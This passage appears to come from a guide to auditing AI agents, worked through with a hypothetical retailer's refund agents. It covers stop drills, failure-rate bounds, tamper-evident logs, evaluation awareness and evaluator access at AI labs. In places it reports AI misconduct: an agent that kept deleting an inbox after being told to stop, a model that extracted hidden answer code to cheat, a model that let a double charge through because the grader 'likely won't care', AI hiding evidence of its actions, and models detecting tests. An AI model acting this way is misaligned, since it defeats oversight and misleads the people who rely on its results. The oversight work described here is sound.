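An auditor can test both kinds of reviewer on the same seeded requests. If the retailer wants a model to screen refunds before staff see them, the auditor can measure how many bad requests the model stops, how many the staff stop, and how many get past both. The auditor shouldn't estimate the last number by multiplying the two miss rates, because subtle requests that fool the model may also fool people, and staff may relax once they know the model has already checked the queue.

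### The timed stop drill

Approval controls one action at a time, so someone must also be able to stop an agent completely when it is already doing damage. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop. The retailer needs a stop control outside the model and staff who know how to use it.

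After an earlier test has established whether ending a grant blocks unfinished work, a drill tests whether people can give the order to stop an agent in time. With a senior manager's consent, but without warning the shift, the auditor runs a scripted agent that sends a blank email about a dummy order to the auditor's own address every ten seconds. Suppose it starts at 14:00. A staff member notices at 14:06 and spends nine minutes finding someone who is allowed to stop the agent. That person gives the order at 14:16, and the last message leaves at 14:17.

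The system meets the agreed criterion that no message may leave more than five minutes after a stop order. But about 100 messages went out before the agent stopped, all but a few of them before anyone gave the order. The auditor should therefore report separately how long staff took to notice the problem, how long they then took to give the order, and how long the system took to stop after the order. The easiest improvement here would be to let any member of the shift stop the agent. That would cause some unnecessary stops, which the retailer can probably tolerate if restarting is quick and safe.

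The drill should also run at night or on a weekend, when the usual administrator is away, and it should include the restart. Before the stop, the auditor leaves several approved and refused refunds waiting in a test copy of the system. After the restart, the auditor checks that each approved refund is sent exactly once and that no refused refund is sent. CrewAI lost its approved actions when work resumed after a pause, so a system that stops correctly can still fail when it restarts. Staff who have seen a restart go wrong may also hesitate to stop the system next time.

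## How much evidence supports which conclusion

Suppose staff refused 60 refunds last quarter, and the auditor checks all 60 against the payment records and finds that none was paid. The retailer now wants to tell its insurer that its agents never pay a refused refund. The records support that claim much better for the past quarter than for the next one.

### Zero failures in n trials

Let p be the true failure rate, meaning the chance that the system ignores any one refusal. If the refusals are independent of each other, the chance that all n of them hold is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, auditors look for the value of p at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

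(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If n independent tests find no failures, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than p, where (1 − p)^n = 0.05. A higher rate would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so p is roughly 3/n when n is large.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
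| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 59 | 4.95% | 5.1% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

An auditor must test 59 items and find no failures to report a failure rate "under 5%" with 95% confidence, since 58 would give a bound just above 5%. The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct bound, not the probability that this particular control fails less than 5% of the time. That probability also depends on how likely such a low failure rate seemed before the test.

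An auditor who finds one failure in 59 items can claim only that the failure rate is under about 7.8%. Claiming a rate under 5% with one failure would have required 93 items. An auditor whose rule is to test another 34 items after one failure, and to pass the control if they are all clean, will wrongly pass a control with a 5% failure rate about 7.5% of the time. The auditor should therefore set the sample size and the rule for extending it before starting.

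The retailer's 60 refusals are all the refusals of the quarter, so if the payment records are complete, the auditor can say without statistics that no refused refund went through in that period. For later refusals, the 60 are only a sample, and the upper bound on the share of refused refunds that the system would pay is about 4.9%, or about three of the next 60. This bound holds only if the model, the software and the kinds of refund that staff refuse stay the same.

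### Different methods and different definitions of failure

The formula gives a bound of 3.0% for zero failures in 100 trials, but Deng and colleagues report 3.7% for the same result in their approval study because they used the Wilson interval. This is an approximation whose upper end after zero failures is z²/(n + z²). With the usual z of 1.96, that is 3.84/103.84, or 3.7%.

Most of the difference comes from how each method divides the 5% chance of error. The one-sided formula allows a 5% chance that the true rate is above the bound, while a two-sided interval allows 2.5% for a true rate above the interval and 2.5% for one below it. An exact two-sided interval would give an upper bound of 3.6%, close to Wilson's. For the retailer's 60 refusals, the Wilson bound is 6.0%, so whether the retailer can advertise "under 5%" depends on the method. The auditor should choose the method before seeing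 the results.

An estimate can depend heavily on what counts as a failure. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to estimate the length of software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The model sometimes cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer. Counting these attempts as failures gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Neither interval contains all three estimates, because a confidence interval accounts only for sampling error, not the choice of how to score cheating. METR concluded that none of the numbers was a robust measurement.

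The retailer must similarly decide whether an agent fails if it pays a refused refund and reverses it a minute later. This is a failure under refusal safety, but a retailer that checks balances at the end of the day would count it as a success.

### Where the arithmetic fails

The formula assumes that every trial provides new information. Suppose the auditor writes six test situations, runs each ten times and gets 60 clean results. If a fault appears only when someone answers two requests in one reply, ten runs of a situation with a single request are no more likely to reveal it than one run. Statisticians adjust for this by calculating an effective sample size:

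n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If an auditor tests six situations ten times each and sees no failures, the strength of the evidence depends on how far runs of the same situation tend to agree. This is measured by ρ, which ranges from 0 for no connection to 1 for identical results. If ρ is 0, the auditor has 60 independent trials, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 4.9%. If ρ is 0.5, the 60 runs are worth about 11 trials, and the bound is about 24%. If ρ is 1, they are worth only six, and the bound is 39%. An auditor who has seen no failures can't estimate ρ from the results, so the cautious choice is to count situations instead of runs.

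Repeated runs can make an improvement look more certain than it is. When Deng and colleagues reworded the approvals, one model completed eight more runs out of 150, but the eight came from only three of the 30 tasks, so chance could easily explain the difference. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Opus 5 model reports average scores over about 3,200 test sessions, from about 1,600 scenarios run twice each. The effective number of independent results is between 1,600 and 3,200, depending on how similar the two results for each scenario were.

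Even a random sample can miss a rare, serious failure. Suppose four of the quarter's 40,000 actions sent money to a thief. An auditor who samples 300 actions has about a 3% chance of picking at least one of the four. A sample with no failures would support a failure rate of no more than 1%, which still allows for up to 400 failures among the 40,000 actions. Whether that is acceptable to the retailer depends on what kind of failures they are.

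Someone who wants to steal from the retailer won't choose messages at random. With a 1% failure rate, a thief who makes 300 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and can then resend the message that worked. A low average failure rate is therefore weak protection against people looking for failures. To assess this risk, the auditor has to examine whether the permissions allow any route to the money.

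### Combining complete checks, samples and targeted tests

Each of these problems calls for a different way of choosing what to examine, so auditors normally combine several.

| Method | Use at the retailer | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Check every record | Compare every refund with the limits, and every approval and refusal with the payments | An exact statement about the quarter, for anything software can judge |
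| Random sample | Read 300 outgoing emails to look for disclosed addresses | An upper bound on how often this happens |
| Targeted test | Examine refunds of $190 to $200, orders with several refunds, and the hour after each rule change | Whether a suspected fault exists, but not how common it is |

Software can quickly compare amounts and dates for every refund, so the auditor doesn't need to sample refunds for that purpose. People should read the emails, because deciding whether a reply reveals too much requires judgement. The auditor should use random numbers to choose emails from the complete list, not from a folder the retailer has prepared. A separate random sample of emails about large refunds would ensure that some are read, since a single sample dominated by delivery questions could miss them.

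The audit report should list the results of targeted and random testing separately. If 5 of 20 targeted cases fail, the retailer's failure rate isn't 25%, because the auditor chose cases that seemed likely to fail. Similarly, if 20 targeted cases and 300 random ones all pass, the auditor can't report them as a random sample of 320. The auditor can still use the results of one method to guide the other. If the random sample contains an email to the wrong customer, the auditor can find out what caused it and search the whole quarter for the same cause.

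### Who writes, holds and can alter the logs

An audit that checks every record can still miss actions that were never logged or whose records were deleted. At the retailer, the harness writes the agents' log, the engineers who built the harness store it, and several administrators can delete entries. An error by any of these people, or by an agent with access to the log, could make a quarter with violations appear to have none.

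*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) finds that most agents write to a simple log file that malicious tools can overwrite. It recommends that only the software running the agent be able to write to the log. That would protect the retailer's log from its email agent's tools but not from the retailer's own administrators. An October entry in METR's *Updates* warns that AI systems themselves are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and recommends treating the tools that record their actions as critical to security.

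A *tamper-evident* log makes later changes detectable. Most designs use a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. Each new fingerprint covers both the new record and the fingerprint before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the new record and H is the hash function. If an administrator changes record 500 from "refused" to "approved", its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. The administrator could recalculate those fingerprints to hide the change. To prevent this, the retailer regularly sends the latest fingerprint to someone outside its control, such as the auditor. Surapani and colleagues describe publishing it in a transparency log, a public list that people can only add to, and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) uses a blockchain for the same purpose.

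If the retailer sends a fingerprint only at midnight, someone can rewrite that day's records undetected until then, so sending one every few minutes is better. In 1997, the cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee described another defence, in which the system authenticates entries with a secret key that it regularly replaces and destroys. Someone who breaks in at noon cannot forge the morning's entries, because the morning's key no longer exists.

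A log can be unalterable and still be false or incomplete. If the harness drops entries during a busy period, the chain will still link the remaining ones correctly. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes between an unalterable log and one that stays complete under a real workload. It also summarises guidance on what each entry should contain, including the agent, the person who authorized the action, the operation, the data involved and the result of the policy check. The guidance recommends writing each entry when the event happens instead of reconstructing it at the end of the task. If the gateway numbers every request before doing anything else, a missing number will reveal a missing entry.

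When several companies run parts of one system, someone also has to keep their records consistent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns this duty to whoever operates the software that coordinates the agents. Developers would build the logging, and the organisations that use the agents would protect it. At the retailer, the email agent's supplier would have to provide usable records, and the retailer would have to make sure an order can be traced from the refund agent to the email agent.

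Surapani and colleagues warn that more complete logs can contain personal data and details of access tokens, which makes them attractive to thieves. They suggest encrypting individual fields, restricting access by purpose and limiting how long the organisation keeps the data. For most checks, the auditor needs the order number, amount and decision, but not the customer's emails.

### Reconciling the logs with the receiving service

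The payment service, which is a separate company from the retailer, keeps its own record of every payment. The auditor should get this record directly from the service, because a spreadsheet that has passed through the retailer's finance team is only as reliable as that team. The auditor then matches individual payments by identifier, order, amount, recipient and time. Comparing totals is not enough, since one missing $150 refund and one unauthorized $150 refund would cancel out.

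An auditor has to match the agents' log and the payment service's record in both directions. Checking each log entry against the service's record finds refunds that an agent reported but the service never paid. The more important test of authority is to check each payment against the log, which finds payments that no log entry explains. Suppose the log lists 3,000 refunds for a quarter and the service lists 3,003. Two of the extra payments are refunds that agents requested just before the quarter began and the service paid just after. The third came from a test copy of the refund agent whose activity nobody was logging, so an auditor could examine all 3,000 log entries and find nothing wrong.

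The payment service can confirm who received the money and when, but not whether the customer was entitled to it or whether staff approved it. Releases of data are harder to confirm than payments. If the retailer runs its own mail server, the same administrators may control both the mail records and the retailer's other records. When an agent reads an order, the only record may be in the retailer's own database, with nothing outside to check it against. The auditor can therefore be more confident that no refused refund went through than that no agent read an order it shouldn't have, even after checking every available record for both.

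### Models that recognise tests

Even a well-documented test is poor evidence about an agent that behaves differently in real use. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort transcripts from a collection of 413 tests and 333 real uses. They scored how reliably each model rated tests as more test-like than real uses, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing and 1 to perfect sorting. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

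Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so the scores show what a model can recognise when prompted. A model may never consider the question during ordinary work, or may consider it and behave the same way. Small differences between models' scores are also weak evidence of a real difference, since the choice of questions alone could change a score by up to 0.08.

More realistic tests are harder for models to recognise, but only up to a point. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a test environment, built at Britain's AI Security Institute, that closely imitates a real coding assistant. When models compared a test with a real session on ordinary coding tasks, the best model identified the test 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Models still tended to recognise tests that offered an opportunity to sabotage safety research, probably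 because the task itself was unusual. Newer models may also be better at recognising tests. In results Anthropic published in July 2026, the same institute asked models to distinguish real sessions from artificial reproductions of them. Claude Opus 5 was right 95% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.7.

Counting how often a model mentions a test would miss much of this. Opus 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in only 9.8% of the institute's ordinary test runs. Anthropic also describes an expense-checking task whose instructions never mentioned grading. The model noticed that two rules charged the same receipt twice and wrote in its visible reasoning that it would point this out, but its final answer included the double charge without a note. A tool that translates the model's internal activity into words produced phrases such as "the grader likely won't care". The case is worrying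 because the task closely resembles an agent's work checking refunds, but it is suggestive at most, since the translations are uncertain and came from an early version of the model.

Researchers disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link unprompted mentions of a test with more refusals and inflated safety scores. It also cites experiments in which changing a model's internal representation of being tested changed how often it complied with harmful requests. But Anthropic reported in June that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that in open models, detecting a test and acting on it are only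 weakly connected. Still, one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

For the retailer's audit, the damage depends on whether the model's own choices produced the result.

| Conclusion | Effect of test recognition |
|---|---|
| The agent rarely asks for an excessive refund | Weakened, because it may ask more often at work |
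| The agent describes refunds accurately to staff | Weakened, for the same reason |
| A second model catches emails that reveal too much | Weakened, because the screening model may also recognise test emails |
| The gateway blocks unapproved refunds above $200 | Stands, because a script made the requests and fixed software answered them |
| Staff notice bad requests | Stands, if the staff themselves couldn't tell which requests were tests |
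| No refused refund went through last quarter | Stands, because it comes from records of real work |

Recognising a test can also make an agent look worse than it is. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly because it has worked out that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. As they recommend, an auditor who reports test behaviour should also report how easily the model could recognise the test. Replaying the retailer's real customer emails in the test copy would make recognition harder, but the 95% result suggests that this wouldn't prevent it.

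### When a finding expires

Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse when their assumptions fail. A change should void only the findings it could affect. The retailer edits its agents' instructions every few days, so it would hardly ever have a valid audit if any change voided the whole audit.

| Change | Findings it should void | Findings that can stand |
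|---|---|---|
| New model release or edited instructions | How the agent behaves, including whether it acts on approvals | Limits that the gateway enforces |
| New version of the harness | Whether approvals and refusals take effect, including after a restart | The payment service's own limits |
| New rules or software at the gateway | Every limit the gateway enforces | How well staff notice bad requests |
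| New tool, credential or supplier | Any claim that all routes to money or data pass through the controls | Tests of the existing routes, if the new one cannot alter them |
| New approval screen, or far more requests per person | How well staff notice bad requests | Limits that the gateway enforces |
| New people with power to edit or delete logs | Reliance on records written after the change | Records whose fingerprints the auditor already holds |

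The finding about last quarter's 60 refusals doesn't expire, because no later change can affect what happened then. It is wrong only if the records are wrong. The 4.9% bound for future refusals, however, should lapse with any change to the model, the harness or the approval rules. The auditor should also withdraw a finding if an incident contradicts it, even if the system hasn't changed.

The retailer can't be expected to remember all of this, but software can store a hash of the audited settings and compare it with a hash of the live settings every hour to detect changes. It will miss changes the retailer can't see, such as a supplier retraining its model without changing the version number, so each finding also needs an expiry date. A year might be reasonable for a fixed limit at the gateway, but a few months would be safer for anything that depends on how a model behaves.

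Retesting a lapsed finding can take minutes or weeks. A script can repeat its 200 requests whenever the gateway changes, and the retailer can keep the old version running until the new one passes. Remeasuring how well staff notice bad requests takes several weeks of planting test requests in their queue, so a new approval screen should handle only a small share of the queue at first, while the auditor collects the results.

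## What the auditor must be given access to

Every test and retest depends on what the retailer lets the auditor see. If the retailer says its contract forbids sharing the payment service's records, the auditor can't find the three payments missing from the agents' log, even though nobody has told the auditor anything false.

### What each kind of access supports

The retailer and the auditor should settle access before testing starts. The table shows what the auditor loses if the retailer withholds each item.

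| Access | What the auditor does with it | What the auditor can't conclude without it |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the policy, and production settings | Compares the rules in force with what managers approved | That the tested limits are the ones that govern real refunds |
| Credential inventory, exported by each service | Looks for every agent and program that can reach money or data | That no route avoids the controls |
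| A faithful test copy | Attempts forbidden actions without doing harm | That live enforcement works for actions the agents have never tried |
| Raw logs, and the payment and mail services' own records | Matches decisions and requests with effects | That no refused refund went through last quarter |
| Incident records | Checks whether the retailer repaired known failures, and looks for similar ones | That past failures have not recurred |
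| Interviews with staff | Finds out what people do when the procedure doesn't fit | That the written procedures describe real work |
| The right to choose tests and widen the scope | Follows a suspicious result into another system | Anything about the parts the retailer left out |

The auditor should read the settings in the live system, since an engineer who exports a copy may pick the wrong version. The auditor should also have the raw logs, because a monthly summary can't show which refund matches which approval.

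When METR reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in 2025, it received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. Existing documents are useful because nobody wrote them to satisfy an auditor. Written answers can be precise, but a company has time to polish them. Interviews let the auditor ask follow-up questions. If the auditor asks an engineer at the retailer which refund tool worries her most, she might mention store credit, which no document lists.

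Brundage and colleagues say auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. How much a refusal should count depends on how much more often companies with unsound controls refuse than companies with sound ones. Suppose companies with sound controls refuse a certain request 10% of the time and companies with unsound controls refuse it 30% of the time. A reader who was 70% confident that a control was sound should then be about 44% confident after a refusal. If a contract does forbid disclosure, the refusal is no evidence about the control, but the auditor still can't draw the conclusion that depended on the missing records.

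### The four AI Assurance Levels

An *assurance level* is a stated degree of confidence in an audit's conclusion, based on the auditor's access and effort. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Main methods | Feasibility, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents, the company's written statements | Tests for dangerous capabilities, document review, interviews with key staff | Possible already |
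| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the inside of key systems, samples of training logs, incident and decision records, staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's tests, checking that the tested model is the deployed one | Early to mid-2026, with investment in protecting trade secrets |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, relevant internal messages, authority to examine any system or decision | Continuous monitoring, review of major decisions as managers make them | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
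| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout, full access for several separate audit teams | Hardware checks, unannounced inspections, rewards for whistleblowers | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the top two levels assumed that significant investment would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

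The levels differ mostly in how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, auditors largely accept the company's statements and can't tell whether it follows its own documents. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, but assume the areas they sampled are representative and nobody is actively deceiving them. An AAL-3 audit should catch most concealment. AAL-4 is for readers who expect the company to cheat if it can, such as governments checking each other's compliance with an agreement on AI.

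Brundage and colleagues designed these levels for whole companies that build frontier models, and much of the access they describe concerns training runs and computing hardware. The retailer doesn't train models or hold its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Its auditor can still grade trust by level, and the levels might be adapted as follows.

| Level | What it could mean for the retailer's agents | What could still escape notice |
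|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | For two or three weeks, the auditor sends messages to the refund agent in a test copy, reads the policy and accepts the retailer's list of credentials | A forgotten copy of the agent with its own payment credential |
| AAL-2 | Over a few months, the auditor gets credential lists from the services themselves, runs the scripted caller, matches the quarter's refunds and interviews staff | A fault in a part nobody sampled, or deliberate concealment |
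| AAL-3 | For several years, the auditor can read live settings and records, receives an alert about each new credential and may examine any system | Collusion with a supplier, or tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Several audit teams make unannounced visits and treat the retailer's administrators as opponents | A method of deception that nobody has thought of |

AAL-2 is probably the right target for the retailer's refunds. It should cost far less than at an AI developer, because there are fewer systems and a separate company already keeps a record of every payment. AAL-4 would make no sense for limits that cap refunds at about $1.8 million a year.

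A single level for the whole audit could mislead, though. The auditor might reach AAL-2 on the $200 limit but only AAL-1 on the email agent, because the agent's supplier provides only written answers to questions. Giving each finding its own level would avoid this.

### What METR could see and publish

METR has tested several forms of access at AI developers. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning text. They also gave METR non-public information about the models' capabilities, how each company used and monitored AI internally, and the pace of progress. METR learned of some of the incidents it studied from companies' private reports, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

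METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make the operation highly robust against attempts to stop it. METR says it could state that limit without the caveats its earlier projects needed because of the breadth of its analysis and the depth of its access.

METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts could go into the public report. Companies could redact or anonymize facts about themselves, and METR mentioned redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

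The companies could also withdraw silently at any point before they approved their information for publication. This is a more serious weakness than the redactions, because a company with embarrassing results could have dropped out without readers knowing it had taken part. METR acknowledges that it needs good relations with the companies, and that this affected the option to withdraw and which redactions it challenged. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

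METR has worked with less access elsewhere. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. But when a company can veto reviews, readers of a published one can't know how many others the company has vetoed.

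Access is of little use if the auditor doesn't have time to examine the material. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack first had two days on site and eventually six. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

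In October 2026 METR proposed a broader assessment that would survey how a developer's models might act against the developer's intentions. Mother Jones reports that the evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions, including the company's training code and simulation tools. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR also asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

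Basing the auditor's access on an employee's is useful because an outsider can't list in advance documents they don't know exist. At the retailer, the auditor could ask to see whatever an engineer would open to investigate a wrong refund but, unlike the engineer, shouldn't be able to change any of it.

### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

*Embedded evaluators* are outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model miss risks from its earlier use inside the company, and that many risks depend on the procedures and controls around the model. The second point also applies to the retailer, whose limits are almost all outside the model.

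In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in such evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge. Neither company had a standard to follow, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that nobody had settled what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. NDTV reports that six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

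Under agreements announced on 16 November, OpenAI will give four organisations some of the resources its researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Six people from Apollo Research will work there for four months, and Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests. METR's first task covers a single large training run. Goodfire will analyse the inside of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

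| Arrangement | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot at four companies | Best internal models and non-public information about them | Companies redact facts about themselves but can't approve the report |
| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessors | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
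| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and records, and approved staff | OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information, though not merely because it is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, alignment tests and their results | Nothing public about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes close to what Amodei promised, although the evaluators can't see everything. OpenAI's arrangements fall well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that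 assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't already approved.

A more basic gap, which the blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is that none of the four is tasked with checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That check is the nearest equivalent to an audit of controls. OpenAI's list of resources, which may not be exhaustive, also doesn't include an inventory of its agents' credentials.

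Interviews work only if staff feel free to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. The retailer could prevent such fears by telling staff in writing, before the audit, that they may answer the auditor's questions without a manager present.

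### Secrets, customers and the auditor's own access

Companies have good reasons to limit what outsiders see. Anthropic says some of its safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of its training and computing power are commercially sensitive. But a trade secret may also be evidence that an evaluator needs. According to NDTV, a person familiar with the negotiations between AI companies and evaluators told Reuters that this overlap leads to disputes and redactions.

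Brundage and colleagues borrow several safeguards from company mergers, where buyers have to inspect a competitor's secrets before a deal is final. Auditors can work on the audited company's premises or on computers the company monitors. A *clean team* can read the most sensitive material while staying out of any decision in which that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Different auditors can examine different parts of the company, so that no single auditor learns all its secrets.

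These remedies have drawbacks. Work on site takes longer and needs the auditee's staff, and splitting the material among auditors can hide a fault that spans two parts. If one of the retailer's auditors sees the gateway's rules and another sees the list of payment credentials, neither may notice that one credential bypasses the gateway, so at least one person has to see both.

Auditors also need to keep their tests secret, because a company that knows the test questions can prepare for them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which, according to Google DeepMind staff, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Brundage and colleagues cite another system that protects both sides' confidential information, which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested, though only on small models outside live use. The retailer doesn't need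 a system like these, as long as its staff can't see the list of seeded refund requests.

Customer data is a harder problem for the retailer than for an AI developer. METR can assess a model's training without reading customers' conversations, but an auditor can't tell whether the retailer's emails reveal home addresses without seeing the emails. Software could replace each name and address with an invented one, using the same substitute in the order database and the emails. The auditor could then see that an email to one customer contains another's address without learning either person's real details. The software will miss some addresses, especially misspelled ones, so a few people may still have to read a sample of the original emails on the retailer's premises.

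The auditor's access is itself a security risk. METR (2026) disclosed that in two incidents earlier that year, attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. It says its safeguards include security tests at least once a year and regular reviews of who has access to what.

Outside tests can also do damage directly. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports that Anthropic temporarily stopped outside cybersecurity testing of unreleased models after its models breached other organisations during cybersecurity evaluations, and that it then imposed new requirements on external testers.

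The retailer should treat its auditor like any other user with sensitive access. Each member of the audit team gets a separate, read-only credential that appears in the inventory and expires when the audit ends. The scripted caller needs wider permissions, mostly in the test copy. Building a copy with the same controls as the live system may be the retailer's largest expense in the audit, but the retailer can reuse it for its own tests after every change.

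### Publication rights and the public summary

Outsiders gain little from the auditor's access if the auditor can't tell them what it found. The retailer and auditor should agree on publication terms before either knows the result. The retailer needs time to correct factual errors and repair any fault a thief could use, but neither requires a veto over publication.

Even a small redaction can remove useful evidence. In 2025 METR reviewed OpenAI's tests of an open model. It wanted to compare the published paper with an earlier draft to show how OpenAI had acted on one of METR's recommendations. According to METR (2025), OpenAI considered the draft confidential and asked METR to remove the comparison. The removal didn't change METR's conclusions, but readers lost some of the evidence for them.

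Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI, as thezvi quotes them, handle redactions better. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It can't publish something it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule guards against rumours, but it also lets OpenAI block a true account that has no other evidence behind it. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can still report that.

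To prevent a silent exit, the retailer could announce the audit before it begins and say when the results are due. Customers and insurers would then know that something had gone wrong if no report appeared.

Brundage and colleagues would let companies publish a summary or redacted version while their boards, and sometimes regulators, receive the full report. MINT Research notes that, starting in 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to publish summaries of independent audits. Such summaries could easily be too vague to be useful. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around a developer's safety claims, which the evaluator tries to verify or falsify. This approach gives readers a definite answer on each claim, provided the summary also covers claims the auditor wanted to test but the company left out.

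A useful summary names the system and the dates, and states what the auditor tested, what failed, what the auditor couldn't see, and when each finding expires. The retailer's could be one paragraph:

> From 5 to 30 October, the auditors tested whether the retailer's agents can refund more than $200 without approval. They obtained a list of accepted credentials directly from the payment service. They attempted 182 forbidden operations in a test copy with the same rules as the live system, and the controls blocked all but one, which used a store-credit tool with no limit. The retailer added a limit on 24 October, and the tool passed a second test. The payment service's records show that none of the 60 refunds that staff refused last quarter went through. The email agent's supplier did not give the auditors access to its systems, so they reached no conclusion about who else receives customers'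 details. The retailer removed one passage, about a fault it is still repairing in another system, and the removal does not affect these conclusions. The finding on the $200 limit lapses after one year, or sooner if the retailer changes the gateway or adds a tool or credential that can make payments.

The retailer may well want to cut the sentence about its supplier. The audit agreement should guarantee the auditor's right to keep it.

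## Who checks the auditor

An auditor with the right to keep that sentence may still agree to drop it. The retailer pays the fee and will choose next year's auditor, so an auditor who wants the work has a reason to be lenient. A reader can't tell whether that reason affected the finished report.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on checking auditors comes from pollution audits of factories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had needed a yearly report from an outside auditor, who visited three times and measured the pollution from chimneys and drains. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

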